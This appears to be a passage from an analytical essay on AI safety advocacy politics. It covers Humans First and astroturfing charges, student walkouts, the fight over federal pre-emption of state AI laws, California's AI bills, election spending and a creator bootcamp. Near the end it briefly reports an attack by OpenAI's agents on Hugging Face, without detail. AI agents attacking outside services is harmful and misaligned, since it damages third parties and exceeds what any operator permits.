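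NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes the campaign that connected these audiences, in which Humans First asked politicians to refuse money from the big AI companies and their investors. The demand was well chosen because a voter can support it for left-wing or right-wing reasons without thinking about superintelligence.

During the New York meeting, Sacks shared an essay by Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, and called Humans First "a censorship power play". Sacks's post drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling". *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in Schachtel's newsletter The Dossier, alleges that effective altruists built a fake movement and recruited conservatives to disguise it.

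### The April split

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First gave up the cross-party model. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes the press release, which describes a group of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", led by Kremer. The Dossier also quotes the release as saying that the progressive staff would "spin out into their own organization". The two outlets quote Kremer's statement in noticeably different words, so at least one quotation is inaccurate. Transformer's reporting independently confirms the plan for a separate progressive group.

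Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the original idea was great in theory, but that left and right have a different "lexicon" and work in completely different ways. She told Transformer that supporters have to trust the people they work with, and that hers would not trust an organisation with official ties to the other side. Schachtel took the change as proof that he had been right, arguing that a real movement can't switch its politics over a weekend without its members revolting. Transformer's reporter thought the criticism had played a significant part in the decision. Kremer's explanation could still be sincere, since the attack would have made trust a more pressing problem.

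The polls suggest that the two audiences wanted much the same thing, so reaching conservatives may have required a different messenger more than a different policy. In a 2025 Pew survey, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Kremer cites another poll in which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favoured regulatory guardrails.

The split caused problems. Allen left because he wanted to stay outside both parties. McCoy helped set up the progressive organisation and then left as well, and by August it was still incomplete. Meanwhile, the conservative half hired six advisers and staff, many of whom had worked on Trump's campaigns.

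In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, language ControlAI would probably not have used. NDTV's *MAGA Divided Over AI As Trump Pushes For Rapid Expansion* reports that three days after the letter came out, Trump dropped a planned executive order that relied on voluntary controls and was weaker than what the signatories wanted. The letter shows that a conservative messenger like Kremer could recruit signatories that other safety groups couldn't, but that week policy moved away from what the letter requested.

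### Who came to the conservative protests

In July Humans First turned to data centres. It claimed 142 protests in 42 states on one day, according to a Fox News report that Instapundit's *ASTROTURF ALL THE WAY DOWN* (2026) reposted. Fox reviewed the group's protest pages and found that the organisers included an Illinois chapter of the Green Party and a Georgia group founded to resist Trump. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) repeats these findings and adds that footage of five protests showed small crowds. Protesters in Gilroy, California, carried signs against ICE.

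These outlets are hostile to Humans First, and five protests out of 142 are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. But Transformer found the same political mixture at the New Jersey protest, where more than 30 people, both Democrats and Republicans, had come to stop one particular data centre. Humans First had invited local groups to sign themselves up, so it took whoever was already fighting a data centre nearby. Its critics called this a left-wing network in disguise. A simpler explanation is that people of all parties dislike having a data centre next door, so open registration will not attract only conservatives.

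Separate messages work best in a private meeting or a letter with chosen signatories. At an open protest the audiences mix, and a journalist can photograph them together.

By October the tailoring extended beyond the reasons for regulating AI to the policies themselves. Gold (2026) reported Humans First's new "America First AI Policy" platform in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Many progressives would find the visa restrictions hard to support. Leicht might welcome this as real disagreement inside the movement. But a legislator could also give Humans First part of what it wants without making any AI system safer.

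### Irreplaceable and the student walkouts

Irreplaceable launched on 28 August 2026 to reach students. Its founders included veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, and it called for a pause on AI and for public control of the technology. Ornstein, who had spoken for Humans First in New York, became its strategist. The progressive half of Humans First was looking for a new organization that same month, but nothing on the public record establishes that Irreplaceable came out of that search.

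Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a sceptical account, describes Irreplaceable's plan to organise walkouts at more than 100 colleges. The group offered organisers $2,000 a week each to look after about a dozen major campuses, contact large numbers of people, arrange political partnerships and run a programme for online creators. At that ratio, 100 campuses would need eight or nine organisers, or about $18,000 a week. Employing them all from the launch until the walkouts on 20 October would have cost roughly $135,000, about two-thirds of PauseAI's average annual spending. This is only an estimate from a job advertisement, but it shows how much faster a new group can move when it starts with money.

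The central organisation set the date and the main demand, a national freeze on AI development, and local groups did much of the remaining work. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) names the Massachusetts AI Action Network as the local sponsor and lists seven universities whose students the organisers expected to take part. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) reports that the president of the state's largest teachers' union joined the protest with his own slogans. One of these, "Schools, not screens", raised an issue that a freeze on frontier AI would not address.

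Nobody has published a reliable count of the campuses that took part. KQED, covering the Bay Area rally, reported events at 50 cities and campuses that day. TGCOM24's *Prima "compagno di studi", oggi nemico*, an Italian article, reports thousands of students and protests in the main cities of 31 states. Neither figure can be compared with the target of 100 colleges, because students from several universities could meet at one rally, as they did in Boston. The Italian article also lists signs, including "Freeze AI Now" and "Pause frontier training now". The first slogan also appears in KQED's headline, so at least some of the central wording spread.

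A few dozen other students marched that day at San Diego State University to demand that California State University end its contract with OpenAI, which it had renewed for three years at $39 million. KPBS's *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* (2026) doesn't mention Irreplaceable, so the students may have had no connection to it. Their signs covered job losses, immigration enforcement, the Israeli military and data centres. California State University could have met their demand on its own, unlike a demand for a national freeze.

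In November nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, after the school used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) credits two students with the plan, so the walkout evidently did not need paid organisers. Irreplaceable's money could instead pay for coordinating a common date and a common demand. The New Haven students wanted the school to ask its own artists for posters and had no interest in frontier training runs.

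### Are these campaigns astroturf?

Whether a charge of astroturfing is true depends on who started and funded the group, and on what the group told people about them. The presence of sincere protesters doesn't disprove the charge, because a campaign can recruit them without telling them who is funding it.

| | Humans First | Irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the Center for AI Safety | The centre's staff incorporated the group and sought a conservative leader for it | An AI safety fellowship's founder described the group as originating there, and Ornstein works for both |
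| Known money | A loan from the centre, of undisclosed size and still unpaid in August 2026 | Organisers' pay of $2,000 a week, with no donors named |
| Answer to the charge | Kremer and Allen deny that funders control them | Protos quotes none |
| People who took part | Mostly residents already opposed to data centres, on the evidence from New Jersey | Students, workers and a teachers' union |

The critics are right about how Humans First began. A research nonprofit set it up, paid its first costs and helped find its leaders, so calling it a grassroots movement in its first month was an exaggeration. But Ornstein told NBC News in March that the centre had incubated the group and lent it money, which the group would repay from donations. Front organisations are usually much less open than that. Kremer has since refused to say how large the loan was, and Humans First didn't answer when Transformer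 asked about other funders.

There is much less evidence for the further claim that effective altruist donors write the message. Coefficient Giving had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and The Dossier infers from such grants that Humans First's staff are saying what the donors tell them to say. The centre answered in March that the less influence effective altruism has on AI safety, the better. Allen said that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail, and he later left because he disliked the group's direction. Those donors would also be unlikely to include visa restrictions in a message they wrote. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which may bias its account, though its article reports plenty that embarrasses Humans First.

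Kremer's denials are only partly convincing. She told the Washington Examiner that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, had not donated to the centre for several years, and that Humans First had already separated from the centre when she joined. But the centre's people were involved in recruiting her, and Humans First still owed it money. She also said that she didn't know who Moskovitz was, which may well be true but doesn't show who paid.

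The incorporation papers are real, but several of the accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Musk owns an AI company, and Nathan Leamer, another critic, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, the political network that technology investors fund. Some of the charges were also weak. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that photographs of Humans First protesters were AI-generated, and Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* put heavy emphasis on the group's use of a left-wing network to set up protests.

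The complaint about secrecy is stronger against Irreplaceable. Its privacy page mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund, but its public pages name no donors. Paying organisers isn't sinister, and unions do it routinely. But union members know that their dues pay the wages, while a student whom Irreplaceable asks to walk out has no way to find out who pays its organisers.

### What disclosure would change

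Humans First suggests that a safety group can't quietly keep its ties and pass as conservative, as Leicht's reader thought it could. Within weeks of the launch, opponents found Zhang and Agarwal's names in the incorporation records and traced them to their employer. Someone will probably look up the records of any group important enough to attack.

Disclosure alone wouldn't have protected the group. Ornstein was open about the loan, and critics still cited it against the group for months. Telling a conservative audience at the start about money from San Francisco might have put some people off, but that audience was going to hear about it from Sacks anyway, in the least flattering version. Losing some support early to avoid losing more later seems a good trade for a group that plans to last.

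It is hard to show how much harm the accusation has done. More than 60 Trump allies still signed the May letter, two months after the first attack. Transformer found that the criticism circulated mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, and the New Jersey protesters knew almost nothing about Humans First. Politicians and their staff are the most likely to care, and Leicht warned that they may dismiss a crowd if they learn that donors organised it.

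Students can also object to not being told about a speaker's role. In New Haven, the school responded to the walkout with an assembly led by an administrator it introduced as a specialist in difficult conversations. The students later found that her job title included AI development, and one of the organisers complained to WSHU that nobody had told them.

Separate messages probably need separate funding to be credible. Humans First changed its name, staff and platform within a year, but as of August it still owed the Center for AI Safety money from the loan that helped it start. Kremer said she planned to speed up fundraising and repay the loan over the following months. If she does, and publishes the amount, her critics will have to address her platform rather than who lent her money.

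## The fight over federal pre-emption of state AI laws

AI safety groups haven't always had to create a messenger for each audience. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. This was a form of pre-emption, in which a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Unions, Republican governors, bereaved parents and Steve Bannon all attacked the moratorium, each for their own reasons, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

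Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea a year earlier, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Supporters said fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimates that the moratorium would have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. It would also have stopped states from enforcing laws they already had, as the blog post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* points out.

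A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd Rule limits it to measures that affect federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to federal grants for broadband and AI. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The bill set aside $500 million for AI, but opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme.

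### Who opposed the moratorium, and why

The opponents' letters and statements gave very different reasons:

- Forty state attorneys general objected, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. In a letter to Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (2025) warned that pre-emption would bar attorneys general from enforcing their own states' laws.
- Seventeen Republican governors defended the right of states to regulate AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led their letter, as the Nashville radio station WPLN reported.
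- Child safety groups wanted states to stay free to protect children. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to lawmakers.
- Artists' representatives wanted to keep state laws against AI imitation, such as Tennessee's. The artists' rights blog The Trichordist called the moratorium a "safe harbor", or shield from liability, in *Senator Cruz Joins the States on AI Safe Harbor Collapse*.
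- Unions feared for state laws that protect workers' rights, jobs and safety. The AFL-CIO and 29 national labour organisations sent a joint letter, which TTD's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* announced.
- Populist conservatives distrusted the companies. The activist Mike Davis called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists".
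- AI safety advocates told WPLN that the industry wanted to avoid accountability. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI could change the world within two years, so ten years was far too long to stop states from acting without a federal plan.

These reasons don't form a shared message. A governor could defend states' rights without holding any particular view about AI, and hardly anyone outside the last group was mainly worried about catastrophe. Amodei's argument appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, which evidently presents the variety as a selling point.

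The variety didn't matter much because everyone, including the Teamsters, the Heritage Foundation and Anthropic, wanted senators to vote to delete the clause.

### How much the opponents coordinated

Most of the coordination took place within each camp. The unions wrote one letter and the governors another. More than 100 consumer and child advocacy groups also called for the clause's removal. The progressive group Demand Progress led a campaign against the moratorium and later gathered signatures against its successors.

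Davis and Bannon ran their own campaign on the right. Davis told viewers of Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, to call their senators. He also said he had texted Donald Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from David Sacks, Cruz and others. *War Room* later promoted Humans First. Neither AP nor Axios reports any joint planning between Davis and the unions.

Some arguments spread between groups, perhaps by imitation. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, repeated the warning about broadband money and said states faced an "impossible choice".

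### The last weekend

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's most vocal Republican opponent, to shorten it from ten years to five and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety. The deal tested the opposition because the exemptions offered something to children's advocates but not to unions.

Opponents attacked the deal almost immediately. Advocates said Tennessee would still lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole. The AFL-CIO (2025) told senators on Monday that the compromise was "dangerously worse" than the original and asked them to support an amendment deleting the whole clause. Davis and Bannon also campaigned against the deal. Late that day, Blackburn withdrew her support, saying the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", as The Dallas Express reported.

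She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate voted at about 4:30 on Tuesday morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Even Cruz voted to remove it. Thom Tillis, who was reportedly opposing every amendment on principle, cast the only vote against.

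The outcome was closer than the 99–1 vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats voted for removal, opponents needed four Republicans to reach 51. After Blackburn changed sides, one reporter counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium, so the outcome that evening depended on one or two senators. Once it was clear that Cruz would lose, his colleagues had little reason to keep defending an unpopular clause.

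Davis credited his own organisation and *War Room*. *The Trichordist* credited Blackburn, and guessed that Trump had quietly allowed the retreat. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) says only that Trump never took a specific position. Advocates probably defeated the compromise, since Blackburn abandoned it within about a day of their attacks and gave a reason similar to theirs. But she had opposed the moratorium from the start, so they were pushing her back to her original position. They also needed a senator with her standing among conservatives to move first.

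The outcome fits Junk's finding that diverse coalitions do well on prominent issues, although it doesn't show that a narrower coalition would have lost.

### Pre-emption returns

Republicans tried again within five months. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reported on new wording that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws. This time its backers wanted to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The AFL-CIO (2025), whose unions represent nearly 15 million workers, called it outrageous that the industry had come back so soon after losing 99–1. The December text of the bill left pre-emption out after opposition from both parties, according to Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026).

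Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal law could already override state laws like Colorado's.

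The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed each of these moves, arguing that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a state can weaken its own law without losing in court. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May while facing suits from xAI and the Justice Department, and EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The legislators may also have had reasons unrelated to the suits.

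The opponents were also starting to cooperate more. In the spring of 2026, the Future of Life Institute signed a labour-led letter about workers, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). Nine conservative groups, including the Heritage Foundation, formed the Alliance for a Better Future in March. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* reported that they planned to spend more than $10 million on advertising and advocacy.

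### A compromise that satisfied some of the opponents

Until June 2026, nobody had offered opponents of pre-emption much in exchange for giving up state laws. That month two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors to check compliance every six months, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, for three years states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI but could still regulate how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

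AI safety groups had wanted duties like these for years, so they had a good reason to leave the alliance, but Americans for Responsible Innovation stayed. Its president, Brad Carson, called tying states' hands a "generational mistake", and the AFL-CIO also rejected the draft, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. More than 130 organisations then signed a letter organised by Demand Progress. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes another letter from groups in Trahan's state.

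The 130 groups wanted a national law to set minimum protections that states could strengthen, not a limit on state protections, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress* (2026). They also feared that even if courts read the ban narrowly, companies would claim that nearly any state AI law regulated "development", and an attorney general with a small budget might give up before bringing a case, according to the copy of the letter from Check My Ads.

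Trahan and Obernolte spent seven weeks rewriting the safety provisions and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would now bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

This version divided the opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had rejected the June draft because its pre-emption was too broad, now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to a release from Lori Trahan's office. Another of her releases, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, quotes praise from Encode, the Alliance for a Better Future and Anton Leicht, among others, but none from a union. The AFL-CIO had said in June that it opposed any pre-emption of state power over AI development, a position that would also rule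 out the July bill.

The groups that praised the bill still had some objections. Encode said important issues remained. AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. But these groups were now working to improve a bill that pre-empted some state laws, while Demand Progress and its allies had asked Congress to reject the bill's predecessor outright.

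The split was probably unavoidable because AI safety groups care most about catastrophic risk, which is also what many state officials are most willing to leave to the federal government. In November the National Governors Association said that the federal government should oversee national and international risks while states governed uses of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, also wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks and states to handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. He still opposed a three-year ban on state rules, telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

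On 19 November Trahan moved much closer to the groups that had held out by proposing "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The 130 groups had asked for much the same thing in June. But the groups' persistence may not explain the change, because Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress and Trahan needed Republican support less. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the new version by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

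### Two attempts to pass a law in California

Advocates who want a new law have to agree on what it says, win a majority for it and get a governor or president to sign it, whereas opponents of the moratorium only had to agree that it was bad. State senator Scott Wiener tried twice to pass an AI law in California, with very different results.

In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the Californian arm of the Economic Security Project, and Encode sponsored SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans, undergo audits, and be able to shut their models down. It would also have required them to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the attorney general could have sued those who didn't. Its supporters argued that companies had already promised to test for these dangers, so the law would make them keep that promise.

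The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk. Opponents included OpenAI, Meta, venture capitalists and several California Democrats in Congress. They argued that it would drive developers away and make companies liable for what other people did with openly released models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of their uses.

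Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53 in 2025. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California arm were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans, with redactions allowed | Required | Required |
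| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Duty of care to prevent catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Serious incidents | Developers must report them | Developers must report them |
| Anthropic's position | Neither full support nor opposition | Endorsed it |
| Newsom's decision | Veto | Signature |

Two of the three sponsors and the underlying fear were the same in both campaigns. The second campaign demanded less, and its demands matched advice the governor had commissioned. It therefore seems to have succeeded because it asked for less of what companies disliked, not because advocates had agreed on a better message. But two bills before one governor are weak evidence, and public opinion had also shifted between them.

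Success in each fight also helped in the other. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, which would probably have stopped California from enforcing the law. Analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought the June 2026 federal draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). That draft also included outside audits, which Wiener had dropped to get SB 53 passed.

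### Leading the Future and the safety committees

The industry's political network, Leading the Future, had centralized funding and a single aim, which was to replace differing state laws with a light national rule. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The network kept one set of leaders but used separate affiliates as messengers, with Think Big supporting Democrats and American Mission supporting Republicans.

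The committees on the other side had no common leadership. Public First's political arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its co-founder, Brad Carson, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation. Two Democratic organisers started Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 with about $5 million and support from unions and technology workers. Seven current OpenAI employees and one former employee gave it more than $215,000, according to International Business Times' *The Fight Over AI Regulation Is Now Happening Inside The Industry Itself* (2026). Guardrails Alliance opposed candidates backed by the AI industry, so Public First's funding from Anthropic could have caused trouble in a formal coalition.

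NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two largest groups. The figures for Guardrails Alliance come from the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules in place of state laws | Stricter regulation | Binding safety rules |
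| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | More than $2 million against two candidates |
| Results | 41 of 48 candidates elected, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 candidates elected | Both of its targets lost |

The success rates are misleading because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, including one in a South Carolina Senate race where it spent more than $4.1 million. Some of the winners it supported also disagreed with it. For example, it spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules.

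The spending totals are uncertain too. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at only $28.4 million in mid-October. Both big networks had largely withdrawn from general elections, so a late increase in spending probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two counts may include different committees.

Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Bores lost his Democratic primary for Congress, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The race also provoked a backlash inside OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after pressure from his staff. The investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. Leading the Future has a clear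 message, but it relies on a few donors, and by October it had reported no new donations for a quarter.

The safety committees supported some important winners. Wiener won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. But Democrats won almost everywhere in November, and two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Many of the candidates Public First supported might have won without its money. Months of AI security incidents and anger over data centres had turned voters against the industry. This fits Goldstone's explanation better than the idea that either style of organisation had won.

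In the new Congress, Leading the Future will also find it easier to block a law than to pass one of its own. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so even if they all agree, they will need four Republicans, the same number that opponents needed to defeat the moratorium in 2025. Those four will have to agree with the Democrats on the text of a law, and Trump could still veto it.

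## Creators and open online communities

The political committees spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterms. Online creators can reach millions of viewers for much less, so AI safety groups courted them too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the groups mostly approached science educators and people who already posted about AI, including the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers. Some of these groups wanted an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, while others wanted people to realise that the time to act might be running out.

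Creators own their channels, so a campaign that dislikes a video can stop working with its creator but usually can't correct or remove it. Anyone else can copy the video and re-edit it to make a different point. Research on connective action treats this freedom as a strength, but Tufekci's work suggests that a following gathered this way may struggle to make decisions later.

### What platforms and audiences reward

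Hashtags such as #AntiAI, #AISlop and #StopAI spread as people repost videos and add their own commentary, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. Nobody controls a hashtag, so the group Stop AI has no say over what people post under #StopAI, though a stranger could easily mistake those posts for the group's own.

The posts that spread aren't necessarily the ones a campaigner would pick. One clip associated with Pull the Plug, which shows a humanoid robot "shooting" a person with a fake gun during a role-play, has more than 300,000 views. A TikTok compilation about people using the AI model Grok to make deepfake images of others without their consent got more than 2.2 million likes, so its audience must have been at least seven times larger. IBTimes UK describes such videos as built "for intensity rather than action". Some people who commented on the robot clip sounded hopeless,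 which probably makes them less likely to write to a legislator. The video about a present harm reached far more people than the one about a future harm, but two videos can't show which messages usually do well.

The best format also depends on the platform. According to TheWrap's *Creators and Platforms Are Grappling With AI Usage in Real Time*, long, well-produced explanations do well on YouTube, while TikTok users prefer quick videos that a human has obviously made. An argument about losing control of AI might therefore need to be a half-hour documentary on YouTube and a joke on TikTok. Even if two creators started from the same briefing, their viewers would hear rather different things.

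Audiences can enforce rules that organisers can't. Hank Green, a science educator with 3.2 million YouTube subscribers, admitted in the summer of 2026 that he used AI to help research his videos. His viewers were furious, and he apologised and said he would step back from making videos for a while. The dispute was about his use of AI, not AI risk, but it matters to safety campaigners because many of them use AI constantly. A creator who warns about AI and is found to have drafted the warning with a chatbot could quickly lose their audience.

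80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in AI safety, claims that somebody is funding bot farms to flood social media with posts against regulation. The writer reports seeing these posts daily but doesn't know who pays for them. The writer proposes that many ordinary people post what they actually think, since journalists and officials spend a lot of time on these sites and may mistake the bots for public opinion.

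### A bootcamp with almost no message

The most deliberate attempt to give up control was Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long residential programme for creators in July 2026. Celia Ford visited and wrote about it in Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. Nearly 60 people moved into Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley that serves as a clubhouse for the rationalist community. Aella, a Substack writer, amateur data scientist and sex worker, organised it with Ronny Fernandez of Lighthaven. MIRI paid for part of it.

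Participants lived there free and had to post one video of at least 15 seconds every day. The video could be about anything, so long as it wasn't "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Anyone who missed the deadline just before midnight had to leave. The organisers therefore used expulsion to enforce a posting schedule rather than a message.

The organisers also tried hard to persuade participants that they didn't have to post about AI. An organiser and MIRI employee who goes by keltan told Ford that people kept assuming the organisers wanted AI safety content, and that the organisers would tell them to "do silly things" instead. Fernandez thought a programme like this would accidentally become an "indoctrination camp" unless its organisers worked to prevent it.

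The organisers had three aims, which fit together less neatly than they might have hoped:

- They wanted better science communication, because they thought AI safety researchers were bad at talking to ordinary people.
- They wanted to help new creators build trusting audiences of their own, which requires leaving those creators alone.
- They wanted a network of well-known friends, and keltan said that if they ever needed to call on these creators, they could.

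The third aim still includes message discipline, but at a later stage. A creator whose audience values her independence might refuse a request to stay on message, or might lose some of that audience by agreeing.

Few of the participants would have met otherwise. They included a 19-year-old Chilean law student whose Spanish-language science videos had almost 100,000 followers, an opera singer from Philadelphia, a former journalist and a woman who filmed herself acting out an AI coding tool's status messages. Some were rationalists who hated short videos but wanted to warn people about extinction. Visiting mentors included Eliezer Yudkowsky and CJ the X, a video essayist who had once told a MIRI retreat that everyone hated them.

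Most of the participants' videos did not go viral, and the most-watched one was a joke about a friend who texts her ex-boyfriend. But two participants' videos show what the organisers were hoping for. Avalon Warren, who has more than 1.3 million followers across Instagram and TikTok and had mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion, made a video about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, debunked false claims about how much water data centres use. His video got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes, compared with 452 likes for an influential essay by Andy Masley on the same subject.

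NessAiver's success would have annoyed some of the London marchers, who had often brought up AI's water use. A programme partly funded by MIRI had produced a very popular rebuttal of a point that other critics of AI were using to recruit people. We would expect this kind of conflict if the groups lacked message discipline, so the programme's reputation for sameness is a little surprising.

### Why nobody argued the other side

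Ford concluded that the story of AI killing everyone "reproduced itself anyway". Fernandez told her that he would encourage anyone to make videos against taking existential risk seriously, if that felt right to them. She watched hundreds of the programme's videos and never saw one that did this. At a July protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race, she saw many posters that participants had made, including "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE".

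Her evidence is that nobody dissented, which is a weaker finding than everybody repeating the same story. Sixty people posting daily for a month would make about 1,800 videos, so she probably saw a minority of them, and she doesn't report how many were about AI. That number matters. Suppose one AI video in ten would have been sceptical if participants had felt free to choose. In a random sample with 30 AI videos, the chance of seeing no sceptical ones would be

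0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04,

so their absence would be fairly strong evidence that something was suppressing them. With only ten AI videos, it would be 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and their absence would mean very little. Participants' videos weren't a random sample, and the same person may have made several, but the calculation shows why a count would help.

If the pattern is real, selection probably explains a lot of it. Aella and Fernandez made almost all the admissions decisions, and nearly everyone Ford spoke to had applied because of Aella. The application form included a deliberately crude sexual question, which the organisers kept even though some people who worry about extinction begged them to remove it. According to keltan, the question let people drop out if the other participants would shock them. It would also have put off many people who didn't already know and like the Berkeley scene, where belief in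 existential risk is common.

Participants may also have come to share a message by imitating the people around them. Fernandez acknowledged that participants who thought he or Aella was cool would have an incentive to agree with them. Participants also lived for a month in a building full of people who feared extinction, and heard talks from some of the best-known advocates of that view. The situation fits Freeman's account, because the organisers had given up formal authority over the message but were still the people participants wanted to impress. A more favourable explanation is that the arguments convinced them.

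Platform rewards seem a weaker explanation. If TikTok had been rewarding participants for talking about doom, those videos would probably have done best, but the biggest hits Ford describes were about friendship and water. The news is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the middle of the programme, which gave everyone who had to make a daily video an obvious and alarming subject.

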